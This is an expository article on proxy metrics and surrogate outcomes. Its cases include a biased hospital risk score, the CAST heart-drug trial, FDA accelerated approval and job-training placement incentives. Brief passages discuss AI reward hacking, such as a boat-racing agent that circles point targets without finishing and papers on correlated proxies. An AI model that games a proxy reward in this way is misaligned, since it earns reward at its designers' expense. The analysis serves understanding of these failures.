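# Designing rewards and incentives when true welfare is not observed: surrogate outcomes and proxy metrics

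## Acting on measures when welfare is not observed

A surrogate outcome or proxy metric is a measured quantity that stands in for something decision-makers care about but cannot observe when they have to decide. Doctors judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure before they know whether patients live longer. Employment agencies count how many clients find work within a few months, and websites count clicks. Biostatisticians, economists and AI researchers have each worked out part of a theory of when it is safe to act on such a measure and how strongly to optimize it.

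### A risk score trained on spending

American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so software picks the candidates. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually full access to one tool's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to the patients.

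Their data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs, but not race) to produce a score for the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them. The researchers linked the scores to medical records, which showed how ill the patients were.

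Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients, and their blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia were also worse at any given score. A simulation measured the gap by repeatedly replacing a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation uses illnesses that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so 46.5% is better read as the size of the distortion than as a forecast of what a better score would achieve.

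The cause was the training label, which was next year's medical spending. The software predicted spending well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But a Black patient generated $1,801 less spending a year than a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, distrust of the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated how ill Black patients were relative to white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a recent article on health data, adds that an ordinary validity check would have passed the model. The article locates the fault in the choice of what to predict, which such checks do not examine.

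Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much the label matters when they trained three new predictors in the same way, each on a different label, and examined the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Training label | Black share of top group | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
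| Avoidable cost (emergencies, hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Scores trained on different labels differ little in accuracy, but the Black share of the highest-scoring group nearly doubles depending on the label. Doctors could override the score but corrected it only slightly. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, against 18.3% if enrolment had been random within each band of scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Changing to a label that combined health with cost had a far larger effect than the doctors' corrections, cutting the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

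Even after that repair, the forecast may not serve a hospital's aim of enrolling the patients who will benefit most. Hospitals assume that these are the patients with the greatest need, and the study adopts this assumption without testing it. Some very sick patients may be too ill for a nurse's phone call to help, but a perfect forecast of illness would still rank them first.

### Welfare, proxies and the paths between them

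*Welfare*, Y, is the outcome the designer cares about but cannot observe when setting the reward or making the decision. For the hospital, it is the patient's later health. The *action*, or treatment, W, is enrolment in the programme. Spending is a *proxy*, a measured quantity used in place of welfare.

A *surrogate outcome*, S, is a type of proxy that someone measures after an action and uses to infer how the action affected welfare. Spending as a training label is not a surrogate, because the software used it to find needy patients, not to judge the effect of enrolling them. Spending would become a surrogate if the hospital rated the programme by whether patients' bills fell in the following year. It would be a poor one, because these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises but also raise spending on primary care and help at home.

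A *treatment rule* assigns actions to people by their characteristics. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, writes it as W = h(X), where X is what the designer knows about a person and h(X) is 1 if the person is treated and 0 if not. The designer typically aims to maximise the average of h(X) · (Y − c), where c is the cost of treating someone. If Y were known, the best rule would treat everyone whose Y exceeds c. Since Y is not known, the designer predicts it from X and treats everyone whose predicted Y exceeds c. The hospital's cut-off has this form, with spending in place of Y. A *reward function* turns what is measured into the number an algorithm or agent maximises, so the hospital's reward function was in effect h(X) · (spending − c).

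*Regret* is the welfare lost compared with the best available action or rule. Nobody can calculate the hospital's regret from its own records, because the calculation requires Y.

The action W affects welfare Y along two paths, W → S → Y and W → M → Y. For example, enrolment might lower a patient's blood pressure (S), which the clinic records, and also raise her confidence in managing her illness (M), which nobody records. Both then affect her health (Y). S and M are *mediators*, variables through which the action affects welfare, and M is a *hidden mediator* because no one measures it or because only noisy proxies of it exist.

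Someone who observes only W and S observes only one of the two paths. That path would account for the whole effect if enrolment did not affect confidence, or if confidence did not affect health. Kasy (2022), in *Discussion of "Increasing the uptake of long-acting reversible contraceptives"*, states the requirement as having no unobserved causal pathways to the final outcome. This idea underlies the surrogacy condition that statisticians use in drug trials.

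Some proxies are not on a causal path to the outcome. Spending on a patient, for example, is more a sign of illness than a part of health. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth draws a similar distinction between subset proxies, which capture some components of value and omit others, and correlated proxies, which measure something else that tends to move with value. The blood pressure reading is closer to a subset proxy, and the hospital's spending label is a correlated proxy.

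### Late, private or without a measure

Sometimes welfare can be measured only after the decision has to be made, as with deaths and lifetime earnings. Kasy gives the example of an experiment on job-search help for refugees in Jordan, which measured formal employment in the short term, although the real concern was employment of any kind in the longer term. Delay is the mildest of the obstacles, because an earlier group of people may already have lived through the whole period. A designer could then use their records to check how S and Y moved together, though only under the programmes that existed at the time.

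In other cases, people know their own welfare but the designer does not. A patient knows how much pain she is in, and a worker knows what a job is worth to him. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economists' term *non-contractible* for facts like these, which the other party either cannot observe or can observe but cannot prove to whoever enforces the agreement. Waiting does not help the designer learn them, but asking people or watching what they choose might, as long as they have no reason to distort their answers and their choices reflect what is good for them.

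Sometimes no measure of Y exists. Obermeyer and colleagues say of health that "there is no single, precise way to measure it", and their count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, though closer to the target than spending was. In such cases, neither old records nor honest answers contain Y, so there is nothing to check the proxy against. Kasy thinks better engineering cannot remove this limit. He argues that inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers people's goals from their behaviour, can correct the weights on components that somebody measures but cannot discover a component that nobody measures.

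Real cases combine the three obstacles. The benefit of a care programme, for example, takes years to appear, depends partly on things only the patient knows, and has no agreed scale. Identifying the main obstacle still helps, because a remedy for delayed outcomes does not help when welfare has no measure.

### A proxy that works until the choice widens

Suppose welfare Y is the sum of a measured part S and a hidden part M, and a city has to choose among three training programmes.

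| Programme | S (measured) | M (hidden) | Y = S + M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 5 | −4 | 1 |

When the choice is between A and B, picking the higher S also gives the higher welfare, because M is the same in both and the difference in S equals the difference in Y. Years of data on A and B would show S and Y moving together perfectly. If C is added, maximising S selects C, which gives welfare of 1 instead of the 4 available from B, a regret of 3. Even A would have been better. Going from B to C raises S by 2 but lowers M by 5, and the measured column shows only the rise in S.

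C can come into consideration in two ways. Someone may invent it, adding an option, or it may have been possible all along but not found until a stronger optimiser searched harder. Either way, a proxy that worked before stops working, although the formula for welfare has not changed. Kasy makes a general point about the second case: the better algorithms optimise the measured objective, the more the unmeasured consequences matter.

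*Correlated Proxies* (2024) follows the same pattern in defining reward hacking, AI researchers' term for scoring well on a reward while doing badly at the real task. It counts a measure as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves true reward below what the ordinary behaviour earned. If city officials used to toss a coin between A and B, ordinary welfare was 3.5, and C falls well below that. In the paper's driving example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, but a policy optimised for the proxy did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), trains against a set of plausible proxies at once, all sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

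With three programmes, the damage happens all at once, but when the designer can make gradual adjustments, welfare often rises before it falls. Neth works through a case with two goods, happiness and beauty, which correspond to S and M here. True value is S + M, neither can go below zero, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^S + 2^M ≤ 20. The best feasible point has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the designer starts at S = 3 and M = 3, with a total of 6, and maximises S alone. Some resources are unused at first, so S can rise to about 3.58 while M stays at 3, which brings the total to 6.58. After that, any increase in S requires reducing M, and the process ends with M at zero and a total of about 4.25.

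That second stretch is *over-optimisation*, pushing a proxy past the point where further gains on it lower welfare. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe it in similar terms and stress that several distinct failures go under the one name. Maximising a proxy doesn't always lower welfare overall. If Neth's example starts at S = 2 and M = 2, maximising the proxy raises the total from 4 to 4.25, because the starting point is poor and the floor under M limits how much can be lost. The theoretical case against maximising a proxy is therefore weaker than the slogans about it. Under its assumptions about scarce resources, the model does establish that maximising a proxy drives everything the proxy leaves out down to its floor, and how bad that is depends on where the floor lies.

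Goodhart's law is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. It comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*.

The law also applies when people who know the rule change their behaviour to suit it. Nobody does this in the example of the three programmes, where C is just a bad programme with a good score. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model such gaming for scores that lenders or insurers might calculate. In the simplest version, a score adds β points for each unit of some characteristic x, and a person can inflate x by an amount a at a personal cost of (c/2)a², where c now measures how costly faking is. Faking adds βa to the score, so people inflate x until the marginal gain β equals the marginal cost ca. This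 gives a = β/c, and every score is too high by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, people inflate x by half a unit and their scores by one point.

A statistician can subtract that point from everybody and predict as well as before, but only if they know c. People still fake, because anyone who stops loses a point relative to the rest, so everyone ends up half a point worse off than if nobody faked. The correction also doesn't help the city choosing C, whose problem is a missing variable.

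### Rewards as contracts

As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue, choosing a reward for an algorithm resembles writing a performance contract, which ties someone's pay to measured results. An ideal contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts leave gaps because the drafters fail to foresee a contingency, find it too expensive to write down, or could never prove in court that it had occurred. Reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the boat circled the targets that earned points and never finished the race. The gap is even wider for chatbots. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

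Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a designer and an algorithm have conflicting interests whenever the written reward departs from what the designer wants, because the system then earns reward at the designer's expense. They are responding to the objection that an algorithm, unlike an employee, has no interests for a contract to compete with, since it has no goal until the designer supplies one. Their argument seems right for the boat, which missed the finish line without having any interests of its own.

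Employers rarely tie pay tightly to a measure when important parts of the job go unmeasured, and Kasy concludes from the parallel that designers may need to hold back a powerful optimiser in some settings for the same reason. Job-training centres paid by placement rates and chatbots trained on raters' approval both test this advice, the first with human agents and the second with algorithms.

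## Heart drugs approved for suppressing extra beats

In the 1980s cardiologists relied on a proxy with far better support than the hospital's spending label. Many people who survive a heart attack have ventricular premature beats, extra contractions that start in the heart's lower chambers and often cause no symptoms. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, and sudden cardiac death usually comes from an arrhythmia, a disordered heart rhythm. Some drugs suppress the extra beats very well. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, the drugs were approved on that basis, and only later trials examined whether patients lived longer.

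### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, reduced deaths after heart attacks, but nobody knew whether they did so by suppressing arrhythmia. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute therefore sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether suppressing arrhythmia reduced deaths. According to the trial's official description, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a pilot study of 500 patients first checked that drugs could safely reduce the extra beats, and the full trial began enrolling in 1987.

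To qualify, a patient needed at least six extra beats an hour on a portable recorder worn for 18 hours or more. The patient's ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat, could be no higher than 0.55 within 90 days of the heart attack, or 0.40 after that. The investigators excluded people whose arrhythmia caused severe symptoms. Every eligible patient then openly took encainide, flecainide or moricizine. Only patients who tolerated the drug, and whose extra beats fell by at least 80% and runs of rapid beats by at least 90%, were then randomised to that drug or a placebo.

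The investigators randomised only people whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so weak suppression of this surrogate could not explain a disappointing result.

By 30 March 1989 the investigators had recruited 2,309 patients, of whom 1,727 had passed the suppression test and entered the randomised phase. The editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that the safety board reviewed the interim data on 11 April and was surprised to find that patients on encainide or flecainide were dying at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs and published the figures that August in their *Preliminary report* (1989). NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final count, which included a few more patients and deaths.

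| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| **1989 report:** patients | 730 | 725 |
| Arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from all causes | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| **1991 report:** patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from all causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |

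According to the final figures, the drugs killed about one patient in 20 within ten months. In the 1989 results, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of death was 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The investigators continued testing moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II, which they also had to stop early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* attributes this to too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks on the drug and little prospect of a long-term survival benefit.

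### Prentice's criterion

In the same month as the safety board's meeting, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a stricter definition of a surrogate. Colleagues writing alongside him accepted a measure that was sufficiently well correlated with the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, asked for more. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate S must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome Y. Two conditions do most of the work:

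P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y)

The first, the *surrogacy condition*, is that once we know a patient's surrogate, the treatment W she received gives no further information about her outcome. (Later versions usually also hold background variables fixed.) The second is that the surrogate gives some information about the outcome. Prentice wrote both conditions for death rates over time. His version of the first is λ(t; S(t), W) = λ(t; S(t)), where λ is the death rate at time t among people still alive and S(t) is the history of the surrogate up to then.

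To see why the surrogacy condition matters, split the outcome by the value s of the surrogate:

P(Y | W) = Σ P(Y | S = s) · P(S = s | W), summed over all values s.

The treatment appears only in the last factor. If the treatment does not change the distribution of S, it cannot change Y, so any effect on survival must come with a change in S that a test could detect. Inferring a change in Y from a change in S requires the second condition. It also requires assuming that changes in S do not exactly cancel out in their effect on average risk, an assumption Prentice thought would usually be harmless.

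A correlation between S and Y does not establish any of this. Prentice restated the requirement by saying that the surrogate must have precisely the same relationship to the outcome under each treatment. Before CAST, cardiologists knew that extra beats were associated with sudden death in heart attack survivors. However strong that correlation was among untreated patients, it could not show whether a patient with few extra beats on flecainide was as safe as one who had few without the drug.

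A measure is a surrogate only for a particular comparison of treatments. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which might work as a surrogate when comparing two drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to work when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, a large heart disease prevention study, the treated group improved more than the control group on blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease did not appear.

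### The surrogate paradox

In CAST, the drugs improved the surrogate, and a better surrogate was associated with longer life, yet the drugs shortened life. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this combination the *surrogate paradox*. They showed that it can arise even when a surrogate meets several of the formal criteria proposed by statisticians. In those cases, knowing the direction of the drug's effect on S and of S's effect on Y is not enough to determine the direction of the drug's effect on Y. In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele traced the paradox to three sources.

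One source is a path that bypasses the surrogate, W → M → Y, where the hidden mediator M might be damage to the heart. Suppose that 5% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, against 2% of patients with few, and that the extra beats cause the difference. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, the drug cuts the number with frequent extra beats from 800 to 200, but it also acts through M to add four percentage points to each treated patient's risk of death.

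| | Frequent extra beats | Few extra beats | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 800 patients, 40 deaths | 200 patients, 4 deaths | 44 |
| Drug, as predicted from S alone | 200 patients, 10 deaths | 800 patients, 16 deaths | 26 |
| Drug, with the added risk | 200 patients, 18 deaths | 800 patients, 48 deaths | 66 |

The path through S prevents 18 deaths and the path through M causes 40, a net increase of 22. Within each group, patients with frequent extra beats still die more often than the others (9% against 6% on the drug), so checking the correlation in either group would not reveal the problem. The surrogacy condition fails because a patient with few extra beats has a 2% risk of death on placebo but 6% on the drug.

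A surrogate can also mislead when it shares a common cause with the outcome. Sicker patients may have higher fevers and die more often, even if fever helps the body fight the infection. A drug that did nothing except lower the fever would then improve the surrogate and harm the patient. Common causes also weaken Prentice's test. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is not equivalent to setting that value by experiment, so data can satisfy his criterion even when the surrogate has no causal role.

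The paradox can also arise when the drug suppresses extra beats in some patients but extra beats are dangerous in others. Of 100 patients, for example, 90 might have harmless extra beats that the drug suppresses, while the other ten have dangerous extra beats that it provokes. The drug then reduces extra beats on average, and extra beats are harmful on average, yet the drug causes deaths. The two averages come from different patients, so they cannot be combined to predict the drug's effect on deaths.

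A bypassing path fits CAST best. A common cause, such as a badly damaged heart that produces both extra beats and sudden death, could explain why suppressing the beats did not help. It could not by itself explain why the drugs killed people, unless the extra beats had been protecting them. Differences between patients are a weaker explanation because of the suppression test, although a patient who did well in that short test might still have reacted badly later, for instance during a second heart attack. The excess deaths from arrhythmias and from shock after a new heart attack suggest that the drugs did something besides suppress beats, but in 1991 the investigators still did not know the mechanism.

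### Ways of validating a surrogate

All the standard methods of validation start from trials that measured both the surrogate (S) and the true outcome (Y). Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed the oldest method in 1992, as a softer version of Prentice's all-or-nothing condition. It measures the share of the treatment's effect that the surrogate accounts for. A statistician estimates the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, first across all patients (the total effect) and then among patients with the same surrogate value (the adjusted effect). The *proportion explained* is 1 − (adjusted effect ÷ total effect). If the surrogate accounts for the whole effect, the adjusted effect is zero and the proportion is 1.

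In the example above, the total effect is 22 extra deaths and the adjusted effect is 40, so the proportion explained is 1 − 40/22, or −82%. If the added risk were one percentage point instead of four, the drug would save eight lives and the proportion would be 225%. The "proportion" falls below 0 or above 1 exactly when a drug has effects in opposite directions. It is also imprecise unless the treatment has a very large effect on the true outcome, which is rare. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) suggested reporting two simpler quantities: the effect on Y relative to the effect on S, and the association between S and Y after adjusting for treatment. Neither quantity solves the problem of common causes.

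Principal stratification, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced, avoids that problem by grouping patients by two potential surrogate values, one on the drug and one on placebo. Patients with the same pair of values form a stratum. Comparing the drug with placebo within a stratum gives a causal effect, because the treatment does not change which stratum a patient belongs to. *Informed decision-making*, a review of these methods, describes one of their requirements, *causal necessity*, under which a treatment may affect the outcome only in people whose surrogate it affects. Suppose the drug in the example never causes extra beats. Then 600 patients in every 1,000 switch from frequent to few, and 400 stay as they are. The drug still kills 16 of those 400, which violates causal necessity and shows that the drug can cause death without changing the surrogate.

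But nobody observes both values for the same patient. Someone with few extra beats on the drug might be one of the 600 or might have had few all along, and telling these cases apart requires further assumptions. CAST would have been poorly suited to this because its suppression test removed most of the patients whose beats the drugs did not change. Principal surrogates are also among those that Chen and colleagues showed to be vulnerable to the paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) gives conditions for ruling it out that researchers can test using only observed data.

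Meta-analysis treats each trial as a single data point. Researchers plot the treatment's effect on the outcome in each trial against its effect on the surrogate and see how closely the points follow a line. This comes closest to showing regulators what they want to know, how much a new drug's effect on the surrogate reveals about its effect on the outcome. It also separates predicting which patients will survive from predicting which treatments prolong survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains how a measure can do the first while changes in it fail to do the second. If every drug carries the same risk of fatal side effects, the whole line shifts down, but larger gains on the surrogate still bring better survival. If the risk grows with the gain on the surrogate, the line may be flat.

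Fitting a line across trials requires a large collection of finished trials that resemble the next one. A line fitted to trials of beta blockers, which did save lives, would have poorly predicted flecainide's effect on survival. In cancer, where such collections exist, most analyses have found weak or moderate links between the usual surrogates and survival. All three methods judge a single surrogate by a treatment's average effect. Economists, however, sometimes combine several surrogates, and a rule that picks treatments for individual patients needs a surrogate that is reliable for each type of patient.

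### Accelerated approval as an incentive

Three years after CAST stopped, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created *accelerated approval*, which openly relies on unproven surrogates. A company may sell a drug for a serious condition once the drug improves a measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, after which the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or withdraw it. Regular approval on a surrogate requires one that is "known" to predict benefit, as *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains. More than 80% of accelerated approvals are for cancer, where the surrogate is often the response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount) or progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies).

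Viewed as a contract, accelerated approval pays a company for moving S and checks Y later. If a drug earns v dollars a year, a company whose drug does not work gains v for each year the confirmatory trial is late. A company whose drug works has much less to gain from delay. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'* (2025) mentions research by Catherine Hwang and colleagues on four cancer uses that companies eventually had to give up, where 12 to 113 months passed between accelerated approval and the first public news of a negative trial.

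Three recent studies examine what happens after drugs are approved. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 cancer indications (each one drug for one use) approved from 2012 to 2020. Du, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, examined the 161 cancer approvals that rested on trials with no control group. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports a 2025 analysis by Ian Liu and colleagues of 50 products for diseases other than cancer.

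| Accelerated approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 for cancer, 2012–2020 | 51 (57%) | 16 (18%) | 23 (26%) |
| 161 for cancer without control groups, 1992–August 2025 | 71 (44%) | 23 (14%) | 67 (42%) |
| 50 for other diseases, 2013–2024 | 19 (38%) | 3 (6%) | 28 (56%) |

The pending shares are partly due to timing, since recent approvals have had less time to finish their trials. The conversions are harder to excuse, because the FDA based 26 of the 51 in the first row on surrogates. The other 25 had evidence that patients lived longer. Outside cancer, 10 of the 19 conversions rested on surrogates. Seven products used the same measure that had supported their accelerated approval, and a second success on S does not test the link between S and Y.

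The missing evidence usually doesn't arrive later, either. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) traced 77 cancer approvals that had been converted to regular approval. At conversion, 25 had shown a survival benefit, and seven more did so over a median of five further years. A drug that doesn't prolong life can still be worth taking if it improves quality of life, but only nine of the confirmatory trials showed such an improvement at conversion, and four more did afterwards. In *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* (Craven, 2025), Liu said that the FDA cannot ask for further trials after conversion. Companies then have "limited incentives to study clinical outcomes", because the result might be negative.

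The case for early access is that delay also causes deaths. Naci and colleagues estimate that 178,708 people on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, received these cancer drugs early and gained 76,164 years of life between them. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the drugs it studied had better results in ordinary practice than existing treatments. Some of its authors work for the drug company Genentech. Such comparisons are weaker than randomised ones, because doctors choose who gets the new drug. Still, some patients with advanced cancer would rather take a drug whose benefit is uncertain than wait for proof that may come too late for them.

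Critics can cite the same Medicare figures. Three approvals, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68% of the life years gained. Nearly half of the patients took drugs for uses in which trials found no survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. The extra spending was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American assessors usually treat as good value. Spending per year of life gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer, and the lymphoma drugs may have shortened lives overall.

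Much of the trouble seems to come from how long the uncertainty lasts. Breast cancer drugs without a survival benefit took 36 months on average to reach conversion or withdrawal, against 16 months for those with one. The incentive to delay would produce this gap, though trials of effective drugs may also finish sooner because the benefit shows early. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life gained fell by about a third. On these numbers, the case for early access to promising drugs is much stronger than the case for letting confirmatory trials run late.

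Abolishing accelerated approval would not end the reliance on surrogates, and could make it worse. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, reports a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 cancer drug approvals. Most were regular approvals based on surrogates and did not require a confirmatory trial. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share based on response rate rose from 10% to 43%, while the share based on overall survival fell from 40% to 19%.

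Another remedy is to reduce the reward until the benefit is known. In February 2023 the agency that runs Medicare announced it would pay less for drugs with accelerated approval until confirmatory trials showed a clinical benefit. Patients would still have had early access, and companies would have had a reason to finish their trials. According to *Clinical and Economic Burden of Diseases with Accelerated Approval Therapies*, the agency never put the plan into effect.

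## Job training centres paid by placement rates

Like drug companies under accelerated approval, American job training centres were once rewarded before anyone knew whether they had helped the people they served. The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982 funded more than 600 local centres, which offered poor Americans classroom courses, subsidised jobs at private firms and help looking for work. Congress wanted the centres to raise their clients' long-run earnings, so welfare, Y, was the gain in a client's lifetime earnings.

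Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, explain why the Department of Labor, which oversaw the programme, did not pay centres directly for that gain. Nobody observes what a trained person would have earned without training, and estimating it well takes an experiment. The one large experiment covered 16 centres, took seven years and cost more than $21 million. The department instead paid centres according to how their clients were doing when they left the programme.

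### How the awards worked

*The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) collects the rules that 16 states used between 1987 and 1989. For adults, the main measures were the share of clients employed on the day they officially left the programme, the average hourly wage of those employed, and the cost per client placed. Someone who arrived with a job and left with the same job counted as a success. In 1988 the US Department of Labor added measures taken 13 weeks after exit. After 1992 it dropped the exit-day measures and banned the cost measures, which critics blamed for short, cheap courses.

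Each measure had a threshold. For most of them, the department started from a level that three-quarters of centres had beaten in the previous two years, then used a regression to adjust it for local conditions and the kinds of people each centre enrolled. A hypothetical centre with more welfare recipients and higher unemployment than average had to place 56.6% of its clients instead of 62.4%. Centres that passed received extra money for the following year, worth 7% of their budget on average and nearly 60% in the most generous case. The rules allowed them to spend up to 30% of an award on staff pay, but few seem to have done so. Managers had other reasons to want the awards, including more money for clients and a good professional reputation. Local politicians also liked to advertise the results.

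### Choosing clients, courses and exit dates

A centre could improve its figures without improving anyone's earnings. The best-known way is *cream skimming*, enrolling the people most likely to do well on the measure instead of those who would gain most from training. Because the measures were averages, a centre that cared only about its figures would have enrolled just one person, its most promising applicant. Mississippi guarded against this by setting aside part of its award money for centres that spent at least 85% of their budgets.

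It is less clear how much cream skimming took place. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) reviews several studies. One, from Tennessee, estimated that the placement rate would have fallen from 70.7% to 61.6% if eligible people had joined at random, but part of that gap reflects who chose to apply. Caseworkers at the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, instead favoured applicants with poor prospects, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest.

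Cream skimming also did less economic damage than its critics feared. Heckman and colleagues estimated the gains from training at different levels of earnings, assuming that training does not change how people rank by earnings. Among women, the gain was roughly $800 over 18 months for almost everyone between the 20th and 90th percentiles. If most people gain about the same amount, centres waste little money by choosing the applicants likely to earn the most, although this is still unfair to the people they turn away.

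Centres also chose which service each client received, and these choices could do more damage. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) gives an example with two groups of clients.

| | Classroom training: true gain | Classroom training: measured score | Job search help: true gain | Job search help: measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
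| Group B | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

Group A gains more from the classroom and group B from help looking for work, but a centre trying to maximise its score would give both groups job search help, and everyone in group A would lose 60. The JTPA thresholds encouraged this sort of choice, because the department adjusted them for the people a centre enrolled but not for the training it provided. Good training can also make the early figures worse, because it leads some people to further study, which lowers their earnings at first and raises them later.

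Centres could also choose when to record a trainee's exit. Suppose a centre must place 60% of its leavers, and 28 of the 50 people who have finished their courses have jobs. Its rate is 56%, so it earns no award. If it keeps five of the jobless enrolled until next year, it reports 28 out of 45, or 62%, and collects the award. In a year when the centre has no hope of reaching the target, the incentive reverses, and it does better to record all its failures at once so that they don't lower the next year's rate. In several papers, Courty and Marschke found signs that centres did time their reports around the deadline.

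### Comparing the measures with real gains

A randomised experiment, though too expensive to repeat every year, provided a way to check the measures. Between 1987 and 1989, 16 centres randomly assigned accepted applicants to a treatment group, which could use the programme, or a control group, which was barred from it for 18 months. Researchers then surveyed both groups about their work and earnings.

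An experiment cannot show how much a particular person gained from training, because nobody is in both the treatment and control groups. Heckman and colleagues therefore estimated average gains for subgroups. They sorted the adults of each sex into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, race and training centre. For each subgroup, they compared treated people with controls and adjusted for the roughly 40% of the treatment group who never enrolled. They also calculated each subgroup's scores on the official measures. If the measures were good proxies, subgroups with higher scores should have had larger gains.

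The table shows how much larger or smaller the gain in earnings was in groups that scored higher.

| Measure | Women, over 18 months | Women, over 30 months | Men, over 18 months | Men, over 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage at exit, per extra $1 | −$578 | −$1,730 | +$465 | −$1,406 |
| Employment at exit, per extra 10 points | −$12 | −$207 | +$254 | +$367 |
| Weekly earnings after 13 weeks, per extra $10 | −$37 | −$121 | +$67 | −$208 |
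| Employment after 13 weeks, per extra 10 points | +$151 | −$187 | +$258 | +$1,872 |

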